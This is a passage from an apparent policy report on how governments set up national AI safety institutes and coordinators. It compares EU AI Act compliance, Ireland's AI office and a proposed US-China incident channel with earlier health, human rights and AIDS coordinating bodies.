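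In the United States, supporters of the national AI safety institute cited foreign institutes to argue for it. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to establish the American institute in law. In their letter, which CSIS quotes, they noted that other nations were setting up institutes and called the American work essential to the country's leadership. Since then, the American body has had to justify its participation in the international network in terms that suit a different government. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

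There is no known case of Network membership saving an institute's budget or powers. A country can also open an institute without belonging to the Network, as Germany did. A budget dispute in which ministers kept an institute because of its international commitments would be stronger evidence that membership protects institutes. Until such a case appears, the Network is better understood as a source of work and contacts for a weak institute than as protection against its own government.

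## What do international bodies ask states to create, and do states comply?

Most international agreements on AI leave each government to decide who will carry them out. By October 2023, the advocacy organisation Global Partners Digital had identified more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance (Sengupta, 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). Few of the main ones call for a national body or a contact person.

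The table lists six of the best known, roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

| Instrument | Legal force | What each state has to name | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Not binding | Nothing | AI in general |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Not binding | Nothing, though it suggests several kinds of ethics body | Ethics of AI |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | A resolution with no duty to create anything at home | Nothing | AI in general |
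| International AI Safety Report | An invitation | One person | Safety of advanced AI |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | One or more oversight mechanisms | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding on all 27 members | Two kinds of authority and a single point of contact | Mostly AI systems in general |

### From advice to a treaty

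The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and advice to governments on research, skills and policy. A government can follow it without appointing a coordinator. G20 leaders later endorsed the principles, which gave them a wider audience, but did not ask states to create a national body either.

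UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, went a little further. In 2021, 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It mentions ethics commissions and observatories as possible ways to monitor AI, and encourages governments to build a network of independent AI ethics officers. These measures are optional and cover ethics broadly, including the environment, gender equality and education, so an ethics commission of this kind would probably not test whether a frontier model can hack a hospital.

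UNESCO follows up with readiness assessments, in which a government and outside experts review the country's laws, economy, research, infrastructure and public attitudes. Each assessment ends in recommendations, which could include naming a lead body for AI. The government can ignore them, but it may find them harder to dismiss than a paragraph in a global text because it took part in the review.

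Sengupta reports that ministers in Latin America and the Caribbean based their 2023 Santiago Declaration on UNESCO's Recommendation, and that the declaration led to an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. The council doesn't give any of the governments a national body.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither requires governments to create a domestic body. In February 2026 the Secretary-General proposed 40 experts for the panel, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. A government can send a diplomat to the Dialogue one year and a technology official the next.

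The 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit may each nominate one representative to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Nominees advise the report's chair and "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". By July 2025, every invited country except Australia and the Philippines had nominated someone, according to the UK government's list of panel members, titled *International AI Safety Report*.

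The nominees had very different jobs. France chose its national AI coordinator, Canada its chief science adviser, Japan an executive at Sony, Brazil a professor and the United States a lawyer at the Commerce Department. No AI safety institute appears in any of the 28 job titles, although several of these countries had one. Governments evidently treated this as a request for a knowledgeable person. A professor or executive can advise on a report, but has no authority to bring ministries together, and the contact may end when that person moves on.

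The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Each state that ratifies the treaty must create or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and give it independence, expertise and resources. An existing data protection or human rights authority could fill this role. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a state could comply fully without employing anyone who can test an advanced model.

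### UNESCO's earlier campaign for national bodies

UNESCO has promoted a type of national body before, encouraging governments from the 1950s to create offices to plan and coordinate scientific research. *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms* (1993), by the political scientist Martha Finnemore, examines how these offices spread.

Finnemore found little relation between the creation of a science office and a country's number of scientists or research budget. If governments had created these offices because they needed them, countries with many scientists and large research budgets should have done so first. Some governments set up an office when they had very few scientists to coordinate. National wealth and military threats did not explain the pattern either.

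UNESCO's activity fitted the pattern better. It had started by helping scientists directly, then turned to advising states by sending advisers to individual countries and holding regional meetings of ministers. Finnemore concluded that UNESCO had taught governments to see coordinating science as something a modern state should do. This is a form of emulation in which an international organisation promotes the model, so governments don't have to discover it by watching their peers.

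Applied to AI, her findings suggest that a global campaign for national safety bodies could quickly produce many of them, including in countries with few AI specialists. They also suggest that some would suffer from decoupling, meaning that they would exist on paper but not do the work they were named for. The number of new institutes would then be a poor measure of the campaign's success.

So far the pattern in AI is almost the opposite. All ten testing bodies with working staff are in rich countries or the EU, where technical capacity is fairly high. This may be partly because no organisation with worldwide membership has campaigned for such bodies. UNESCO promotes ethics, while AI safety institutes spread through summits to which Britain, South Korea and others invited a limited group.

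Another weakness in the comparison with science offices is that AI safety institutes need more resources. An office that coordinates research can start with a few officials and a list of laboratories, while testing frontier models also takes scarce specialists, computing power and the cooperation of companies that are usually in another country. A poor country could announce an institute as easily as it could once announce a science council, but making the institute work would take much longer.

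Governments also have more sources of advice today than in the 1960s, when many of the states UNESCO advised were newly independent and building ministries from scratch. A government that wants advice on AI can turn to UNESCO, the OECD, the EU or the British institute, which favour different arrangements. The common-shock objection would also apply to a UN campaign, since AI incidents give governments their own reasons to act.

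### What Article 70 requires

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of whether a legal duty works better than advice. Because the Act binds member states, it is closer to coercion than to emulation, although they helped write it.

Article 70 of the act required each member state to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. There are two kinds:

- A **notifying authority** approves and monitors the organisations that check certain high-risk AI products before they go on sale.
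- A **market surveillance authority** supervises AI systems already in use or on sale. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

A member state may name several of each, but it must choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact on the act for the public, other member states and the Commission. In Germany this is the network regulator, whose page *Single Point of Contact* describes the role as the sole point of contact for the Commission and counterparts in other member states.

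Article 70, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, also requires governments to give these authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". Governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation. A finance minister might consider five specialists enough for a small country, while the authority's head might want thirty.

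The Commission's AI Office, not these national authorities, supervises general-purpose AI models across the EU. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, under some of the act's rules the office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines.

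Suppose a Polish company uses an American general-purpose model to build software that ranks job applicants. The Polish authority would normally deal with the case if the software treated women unfairly, but the AI Office would handle it if the underlying model turned out to help people build weapons. The recent incidents with AI agents have followed this division. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices.

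The act therefore requires member states to have regulators for AI products, but not the kind of national AI safety coordinator that tests frontier models. France and Germany created their institutes separately from the act, and a member state without one can still comply with Article 70.

### How many states complied?

Most member states missed the deadline, and most still had no final arrangement fifteen months later.

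| Date | What the source counted | Result, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | States with no public information about their authorities | 13 |
| 3 September 2025 | States on the Commission's list of contacts | 7 |
| March 2026 | States on the Commission's list of contacts | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | States that had designated both kinds of authority | 9, with 12 part of the way and 6 with none |
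| 9 November 2026 | States that were late in naming their authority | 16, of which 10 had a provisional decision and 6 had none |

The July figure comes from a legal survey, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The first September count comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), which named the seven states as Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Italy had joined them by the March count, reported by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The June figures are from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and tracks the act country by country. The latest count is from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report that cited confirmation from the Commission.

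Probably between three and eight states met the deadline, depending on whether one counts names sent to the Commission or completed legal decisions. A month after the deadline, the Commission listed seven states, but it later marked the decisions of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting final adoption at home. Latvia had not settled on a notifying authority by June 2026. In its review that year, the Takshashila Institution counted only three states with both kinds of authority. Denmark wasn't on the Commission's list, but its law naming both took effect on the day of the deadline.

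The November report implies that 11 states had complied by late 2026, two more than the Future of Life Institute counted in June. The two sources disagree about individual countries. The Institute counted Hungary as complete because a government decree had named a minister and an accreditation body, but the November report puts Hungary among the six states with no authority, alongside Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia.

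In August 2026, a year after Denmark's law took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had yet to appoint a national supervisor. The new transparency rules had just begun to apply, and the earlier Danish law may not have covered them. If so, Denmark had an authority for only some parts of the act.

Governments responded much better to easier requests. The act also required them to list the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an ombudsman or data protection authority, by November 2024. All 27 had done so by June 2026. Most of these bodies already existed, so governments only had to name them. 28 of 30 countries had also nominated someone for the International AI Safety Report, though no law required it. These requests differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that the cost and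 difficulty of a request matter at least as much as its legal force.

Compliance also had little to do with technical capacity. By June 2026 Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia had named both kinds of authority, while France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had not finished. This resembles Finnemore's finding about science offices, though here a law required every country to act at the same time. Small states may have finished sooner because they had fewer regulators to consult. Cyprus gave all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications, whereas a Dutch draft law divided the work among ten authorities.

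### Why so many were late

A government that wants to give an authority the power to fine companies usually needs a new national law. The German cabinet adopted a draft in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and both houses of parliament still had to approve it. Poland's lower house passed its law in June 2026. Until such a law takes effect, a government may know which authority it wants but be unable to give it that power.

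The act also left the design to each state, so ministries could disagree about it. France plans to involve 14 existing bodies. Poland chose to build a new commission, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The French plan requires more coordination, while a new commission has to find staff and premises before it can start supervising.

Money and staff were a problem well before the deadline. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* reported a May 2025 warning from Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more. His warning was general, and a shortage of money better explains why a state's authority is weak than why the state has not formally named one. But a ministry may be reluctant to take on duties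 if it expects no budget for them.

In 2026 the EU postponed the act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This reduced the urgency for governments that had not yet named an authority, because they had less to supervise than they had expected.

Governments have faced few consequences for being late. The Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may lead to court and eventually to fines. In September 2026 it sent member states the procedure's first formal letters over other overdue laws. All 27 received one about industrial pollution, and 26 received one about the gas market. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* does not list AI among the subjects. The Commission could be handling the AI Act separately, because the Act is a regulation and applies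 directly, while the letters concerned directives, which governments must write into national law.

In November 2026 Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late states. He said states that missed their own deadlines should stop blaming the EU for falling behind on AI. The Commission might hesitate to take more than half of the member states to court, particularly while it needs their support for other AI plans, but the longer the late states face no consequences, the less credible the next deadline becomes.

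The delays also affected cooperation. A Portuguese official told ECO News that the AI Board, where member states' representatives discuss how to apply the act, moved a meeting from September to October 2025 because most states were behind. States without an authority could still take part. Greece, for example, had sent its digital ministry to an earlier meeting.

### Ireland: fifteen authorities and one office

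Ireland was one of the first states to name its authorities under the EU AI Act. By September 2025 the government had designated 15 bodies to enforce the act in their own fields, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). They include the central bank, the media and railway regulators, the health service, the data protection commission and two government ministers. The government separately designated nine public bodies to protect fundamental rights.

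Having 15 authorities could cause confusion. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would deal with the Central Bank, but a customer who suspected discrimination might complain to the Data Protection Commission. If the same software screened job applicants, the Workplace Relations Commission could become involved. Each authority would see only part of the problem, and few are likely to have their own AI specialists.

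The government's answer was a National AI Office with four functions:

- coordinating the other authorities so that they apply the act consistently
- serving as Ireland's single point of contact
- giving the other authorities access to central technical expertise
- running a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision, and promoting the use of AI in Ireland

In the meantime, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment became the single point of contact, and the authorities met in a National AI Implementation Committee. The government planned to open the office by 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the office as forthcoming.

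The shared technical expertise is probably the most useful part of this design, because the 15 bodies could stay responsible for their own fields and call on one central team for difficult cases. This works only if the team is large enough and the bodies ask it for help early.

The office would also lead the country's efforts to adopt AI, which could distract it from helping authorities enforce the rules on companies. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said Ireland's ambition was to lead the world in AI adoption, with "proportionate regulation". A company might be more willing to test an unfinished product with an office that wants it to succeed, but the office may find it harder to give unwelcome advice to a company it has just helped.

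The Irish office would only partly meet the definition of a national AI safety coordinator. It would coordinate work on the risks of AI, including systems built on advanced models, but the plan did not give it the job of testing the models themselves. Several large technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but the Commission still supervises their general-purpose models.

### New agreements under negotiation

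Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, to create an international body that would monitor advanced AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU is pursuing an agreement on the safety of advanced AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A monitoring body would need reliable information from its members, so it might eventually ask each of them to name an office. These proposals are too recent to show whether it would.

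Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, with work starting as soon as Britain takes over the presidency, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In his announcement, he proposed duties mostly for developers and did not ask governments to name a body or a contact.

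The compact would nevertheless need national contacts to work. A developer that discovers its AI agent has broken into another country's health system has to know whom to call there. A single point of contact in each country would be enough for this, and an existing cyber security agency could provide it. The compact's promise of independent checks on developers is harder to keep, because someone has to decide which experts are qualified and what they may see.

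In a speech in September 2026, Burnham pointed to the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model, saying that the G20 had formed small working groups and agreed on principles for each country to apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). But in 2008 the large economies already had central banks and financial regulators that could put principles into practice. Only eight of the G20's nineteen member countries have a working body that tests advanced AI: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The others would have to find someone else to apply technical standards, or rely on foreign testers.

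A channel between the United States and China would depend even more on named contacts. The two governments' summit in Washington in late September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, but American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The line would let either side quickly warn the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a channel for rapid warnings (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

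Such a warning can help only if a company notices the incident and tells its own government, officials decide it is serious enough to report abroad, and someone on the other side receives the message, believes it and acts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other.

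Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of the necessary expertise, but the AI czar is closer to the president. China has no clear AI safety institute, so its choice is harder to predict. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

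Each country would need an office staffed at all hours and a known way to confirm that a message is genuine, though the two institutions would not have to be identical. Staff would have to understand a technical warning well enough to tell a dangerous failure from an ordinary hack. They would also need permission to share some details without revealing how a company's model works or how the government detected the problem. Triolo said that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

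Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The official who receives that news needs authority as much as technical skill, because someone three or four levels below a minister could understand the warning but would still have to wake people far above them.

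## What became of national coordinators in health and human rights?

Three older kinds of national body have spread to many more countries than AI safety institutes have: the health offices that warn other countries of outbreaks, independent human rights institutions, and national AIDS commissions. Researchers have had time to study how they turned out. Governments created them readily, but many lacked the authority or independence to do their work.

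### How researchers detect decoupling

Decoupling is when a body exists on paper but does not do its work. It can be deliberate, as when a government creates a human rights commission to impress foreign governments and then ignores it. It can also happen when a government means well but has too little money or too few trained staff. An outsider may not be able to tell whether the decoupling was deliberate.

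Researchers detect decoupling by comparing what an office should do under a treaty, statute or decree with evidence of what it does. They can ask the staff, which takes few resources but relies on people to judge their own office. They can also send the office a mock alert and see whether anyone answers. Similar offices in other countries can review its work. With data from enough countries, researchers can also test statistically whether offices with certain powers do better.

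A country's results alone are a poor guide to how well its coordinating body worked. Its HIV rate may fall because doctors acted early, even if its AIDS commission did very little. A human rights institution may work hard while the government becomes more repressive.

### Health focal points: easy to reach, short of authority

The International Health Regulations (2005) are a binding agreement on how states deal with diseases that could cross borders. Article 4 requires each of the 196 parties to name a National Focal Point, which must be an office, not an individual. The focal point sends urgent messages to the World Health Organization (WHO) and passes information between the WHO and its own country's ministries. If an event might be an international emergency, the government must report it through the focal point within 24 hours of assessing it.

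Suppose several farm workers fall ill with an unusual flu. The health ministry knows about the patients, the agriculture ministry knows which flocks are sick, and the border agency may know who has travelled. The focal point has to get information from all three before it can send a useful report.

The International Health Regulations took effect in 2007, and *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012) reports that all but one of the parties already had a focal point.

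*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) examines how well these offices worked. The WHO commissioned the research. In October and November 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers sent 56 questions to all 196 focal points, and 121 answered at least some of them.

| Subject | What focal points reported |
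|---|---|
| Knowledge | 96% had the expertise to discuss an event with the WHO |
| Other ministries | 55% thought that most or all colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to contact them |
| Access | Nearly 10% could not reach the ministries and decision-makers they needed |
| Authority | Over 35% needed officials in other ministries or agencies to clear a report to the WHO |
| Staffing | 59% of respondents had worked there for at least five years, but 31% of focal points said a shortage of people affected how quickly they reported |

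The focal points' main weakness was therefore their position in government, not their staff's knowledge. Of the focal points surveyed, 79% were in the health ministry, which usually cannot give orders to the ministries for agriculture or trade. Lack of authority affected the timing of reports for 41%, and worries about tourism or trade did for 33%. The rule allows 24 hours to report an event after deciding that it qualifies, but 28% usually took 48 to 72 hours.

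These answers may make the system look better than it was, because offices that had few staff or a nervous minister were probably less likely to reply. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all respondents said they knew whom to contact at the WHO, yet 53% said uncertainty over how to report an event affected the timing of their reports.

Exercises avoid some of these problems. The WHO's Western Pacific office has run one almost every year since 2008 to see how focal points respond to a simulated event. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025), in *Exercise Crystal*, found that on average 99% of focal points were accessible by email. This is strong evidence that governments can keep a contact point open for many years, but it does not show that the person who answers could persuade a trade minister to allow the release of bad news.

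Official reviewers had known for years that the focal points lacked authority. According to Packer and colleagues, three successive review committees criticised the focal points' performance or powers. The third, which studied the response to Ebola, also found that senior officials knew little about the focal points' role.

In 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) to require a National IHR Authority in addition to the existing focal point. *The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations* describes the focal point as a round-the-clock channel to the WHO, and the new authority as the body that coordinates ministries at home. Governments had expected the focal point, a communications office, to coordinate ministries without giving it the powers to do so. According to the paper, the change is likely to move assessments away from counting meetings and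 towards checking whether the coordinator has a legal basis and can get decisions made.

The amendments took effect in September 2025, though 11 of the 196 parties rejected them, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. It is too early to know whether the new authorities will work. The WHO cannot compel governments to act. A health ministry that only gives its focal point a second title will have the same trouble with other ministries as before.

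### Human rights institutions: rules that peers can check

A national human rights institution is a public body, such as a commission or an ombudsman, that promotes human rights and holds its government to account. The United Nations has promoted such institutions since 1993 through a standard called the Paris Principles. The principles cover an institution's independence, jurisdiction, mandate and membership, and call for adequate funding and members from different parts of society.

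National human rights institutions had spread to almost 120 countries by 2017, although no treaty obliged every country to create one. They spread more slowly than health focal points, which took about five years, but they are much more awkward for a government to create because their job includes criticising it. Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016) examined why so many countries created them, and pointed to the UN's part in promoting an unusual set of design safeguards.

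The institutions check one another through the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), for which the UN human rights office acts as secretariat. The alliance's accreditation subcommittee decides whether each applicant complies with the Paris Principles. Full compliance earns A status, and partial compliance earns B status. An institution with A status may speak at the UN Human Rights Council, so its staff have a reason to keep it. The subcommittee can also begin a special review if it thinks an institution's circumstances have changed, according to a United Nations report.

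After a special review in October 2025, the subcommittee recommended downgrading Iraq's High Commission for Human Rights to B status, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025). Earlier downgrades include Sri Lanka in 2007, Honduras in 2010, Thailand in 2014 and Venezuela in 2015. Other governments and campaigners can see from a downgrade that something is wrong, but the downgrade does not close the institution or restore its independence.

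*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) combined a statistical comparison of countries with case studies, and concluded that formal safeguards contributed greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and in countries changing political systems. This is surprising, because one might expect a government that ignores its constitution to ignore an ombudsman's founding law too.

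The power to handle complaints from the public was particularly useful. Linos and Pegram explain that it helps an institution build broad support. Someone who got a pension paid or a relative released with the ombudsman's help has a reason to object when a minister attacks the office. An institution that only writes reports for the government has fewer such supporters.

This finding is open to doubt because governments choose the safeguards themselves. A government that wants an effective institution may both give it strong rules and cooperate with it, so the government's good intentions, rather than the rules, could explain the institution's effectiveness. The results from authoritarian countries make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the problem remains.

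Formal rules also don't protect institutions from everything. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission had its workforce halved, according to a 2012 Guardian report cited by Linos and Pegram.

Linos and Pegram treated Peru's ombudsman, which was based on the 1993 constitution and a detailed 1995 law, as a success under a hostile government. But in October 2025 the subcommittee decided to review the office after a coalition of 74 civil society organisations complained. GANHRI was concerned about the office's independence and its willingness to deal with systemic abuses, and noted that it had not responded. Gabriela Mundo of the Due Process of Law Foundation, a campaign group, argued in *When the guarantor fails* that the office had lost credibility and much of its capacity to intervene.

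In April 2026 the subcommittee nevertheless recommended that the office keep its A status, according to GANHRI's *SCA Recommendation for Peru* (2026). Either the critics had overstated the problem or the peer reviewers were too lenient. If the critics are right, a strong founding law cannot make an office's leaders use their powers, even though it can protect the office from its enemies.

Peer review gives reviewers a reason to be lenient, because each runs an institution that others will review. In 2016, for instance, campaigners complained that Qatar's committee had kept its A status despite lacking independence from the government. But peers also know the usual excuses, and a government may find it harder to dismiss their criticism as foreign interference.

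### AIDS commissions: a template with money attached

A national AIDS commission is a high-level council that brings together ministries, charities, religious groups and people living with HIV, with a secretariat to carry out its decisions. Dickinson (2014), in *Experiences and critical reflections of multi-stakeholder governance processes*, notes that the commission usually sits under the president or prime minister. The idea was that HIV also concerned schools, employers and the army, so the health ministry could not deal with it alone.

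UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, promoted the commissions under the "Three Ones" principle: one national coordinating body, one national plan and one system for monitoring results. From September 2000, the World Bank's main AIDS programme for Africa funded only countries that had a high-level coordinating body. The Global Fund, which began work in 2002, set a similar condition. This is close to what scholars of policy diffusion call coercion, since governments that needed the money could hardly refuse.

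The HIV Leadership Forum's *Leveraging Country Leadership to Advance Resilience for a Sustainable HIV Response* (2025) describes a group of the commissions' directors with members in 38 countries, so at least that many countries have created one. The pace of adoption is hard to measure exactly. Uganda had a commission by 1992, but the funders' conditions probably sped up the spread after 2000.

Putzel (2003), in *Institutionalising an Emergency Response*, used interviews and documents to study Uganda and Senegal, two countries that had been unusually successful against HIV. The funders presented their template as a lesson from such successes. Putzel found that the health ministries had done much of the work, with strong support from national leaders, and that the commissions often got in the way.

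In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni led a national committee from 1986, while the health ministry ran surveys, public education and the blood bank. The World Bank then urged him to create a broader commission. Eleven ministers sat on the commission, so it struggled to get enough of them to attend meetings. Its founding law did not make clear how it should work with ministries. The commission was supposed to coordinate other people's projects, but it soon began to run its own.

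By 1997 the commission had spent its initial funding, and the donors were disappointed. The government put it back under the health ministry, where it did almost nothing. Two years later, under pressure from the World Bank, the government revived it and returned it to the president's office. Ministries then fought over the new money. The law meant to settle the commission's mandate was still a draft in January 2003.

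Senegal already had a committee under its health ministry that worked well with other ministries and religious leaders, and HIV prevalence had stayed below 2%. In December 2001, weeks before the World Bank's board was due to consider a loan, the president created a new council by decree. One veteran of the campaign asked why anyone would "change a winning team". According to the people Putzel interviewed, the new council led to confusion and another contest for funds.

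In *The global fight against AIDS*, Putzel (2004) added evidence from Malawi and concluded that the commissions had not worked well and might have weakened health ministries. He objected to requiring the same stand-alone body everywhere, but not to involving many parts of government. His evidence is detailed but comes from a few countries, and health officials who had lost money or influence to a commission had reason to criticise it. However, he reported that the World Bank's own review had found similar problems elsewhere.

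Later research suggests that overlap was common but avoidable. *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* (2010) mapped the coordinating bodies in seven countries. All seven had a commission or similar body before they received Global Fund money for HIV, but more committees came with new donors, and the countries were still some way from having a single coordinating body. *A decade of aid coordination in post-conflict Burundi's health sector* found that the country's separate health and HIV authorities regularly discussed HIV together only in a committee that existed to write funding proposals.

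Rwanda did better. *Transitioning to Country Ownership of HIV Programs in Rwanda* credits early agreement on one coordinating body, one plan and one monitoring system with easing the transfer of programmes from charities to the health ministry. Rwanda may have done better because it used its coordinating body to strengthen the ministry rather than compete with it.

Merging a specialised body into a broader one can weaken work on its original subject. Iran folded its AIDS council into a council for health and food security, whose members then gave more of their attention to cancer, heart disease and other subjects. *Comprehensive analysis of the HIV/AIDS policy-making process in Iran* reports that coordination on HIV weakened and that some officials wanted the old council back.

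The commissions faced a much bigger test in January 2025, when the United States abruptly stopped its HIV funding. The HIV Leadership Forum surveyed its members that spring, and 18 countries replied. All of them kept providing treatment through government clinics, but three-quarters said sites run by charities and community groups had stopped working. Twelve countries alone lost more than 120,000 donor-funded workers and volunteers. Data systems also failed where charities had owned the servers or paid for the licences.

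The pattern suggests that services inside the state were more likely to survive than services donors had built outside it. But the survey has little information about the commissions themselves, such as how many kept their budgets or their access to the president, and the commissions' own staff supplied the answers. The commissions helped get presidents, parliaments and finance ministries to look for replacement money, which is a coordinator's job, though officials might have done this without them.

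Countries had little time to adjust. Nigeria's national AIDS agency estimated that foreign donors had paid for about 80% of the country's HIV spending since 2005, according to Nigeria Health Watch. UNAIDS (2025) expected donor support to fall further. Uganda is still the clearer example of how losing donor money can affect a commission itself. Its commission's mandate shrank in 1997, as soon as the first donor funding ran out.

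### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The cases suggest that governments will quickly create an AI contact point if a treaty provides for one, and that it will probably respond to messages. But it may need permission from other parts of government before it can send a warning. These might include the intelligence agencies, the trade ministry and a ministry that wants the AI developer to build a data centre. An agreement on AI incidents could therefore specify who may send a warning and how long other ministries have to object.

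| | Health focal points | Human rights institutions | AIDS commissions | AI safety bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outside reason to create one | A treaty requires it | A UN standard and a voice at the UN | A condition of funding | The example of other countries |
| International check | Exercises and surveys | Review by peers | Evaluations by donors | None that is regular |
| Where the key information is | In clinics and ministries at home | With people who complain | In clinics and surveys at home | In a few companies, mostly abroad |

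Exercises would be the easiest practice to borrow. The International Network, or the governments that want an AI incident channel, could send each national contact a mock report of a runaway AI agent and record who answered, how soon, and whether that person could reach a minister. This would cost little and would reveal problems that can't be seen in a membership list.

Peer accreditation is harder to copy. The Network has only ten members, they depend on one another for test methods, and a low grade for the United States or Britain would be awkward for everyone else. A grade also needs to bring some benefit. Human rights institutions care about theirs because they want to speak at the UN, but an AI institute with good access to developers might not care what its peers think. More modestly, the Network could publish whether each member has a budget, staff and a written mandate, without giving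 a grade.

Linos and Pegram's finding about complaints raises a problem for AI safety institutes, which mostly serve ministers and other experts. Few citizens would notice if one closed. An institute that also received reports of harm from hospitals, businesses and the public might gain defenders and useful evidence. But it is only a guess that this would work in AI, and complaints about chatbots could overwhelm a small team of testers. A regulator or consumer agency might have to sort the complaints first.

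The lesson of the AIDS commissions is that a coordinator added to a system with capable technical staff should not compete with them for money or projects. In Germany, for example, a separate company for the AI institute could either serve as a joint organization for its two parent agencies or become their rival. Germany could easily repeat Uganda's mistake if the law did not specify who tests models and who coordinates.

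The funding lesson applies less directly to AI institutes in rich countries, because their own governments pay for them and a foreign donor cannot end them by withdrawing support. It matters more for poorer countries that may build an institute with British or other foreign help, because the institute could stop working when that help ends, as some HIV data systems did.

Coordination is harder for AI than for health. AI has no treaty comparable to the International Health Regulations, and a treaty that bound only governments would not be enough. A health ministry can usually investigate an outbreak on its own territory, but most governments learn about a fault in a frontier model only if a foreign company tells them.

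Reporting could also be simpler for AI than for disease, because a handful of frontier developers could report most serious faults in the newest models, while a disease can appear in any village. But a developer that supplies many countries has more power over a government than a single clinic has over a health ministry. It may resist telling one government what it has not told another, and could refuse to work with an institute that publishes embarrassing results.

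The Paris Principles have lasted since 1993 because independence and fair appointments mean much the same from one decade to the next, but a test for AI models can be out of date within months. An AI institute may therefore keep its legal safeguards and still lose the ability to do its job. Anyone checking for decoupling in AI would need to look at the institute's recent work, such as which models it has tested this year and whether it had access to them before release.

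Expertise may be the largest difference between health focal points and AI safety coordinators. Almost all the health focal points that answered the survey said they had the knowledge they needed, and their main difficulty was getting the rest of government to cooperate. Most countries have doctors and epidemiologists who can staff such an office, but far fewer have people who can test a frontier model. Without them, an AI body could have a clear mandate and direct access to the president but nobody able to judge whether a warning was real.

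## How have the British and American mandates changed since 2023?

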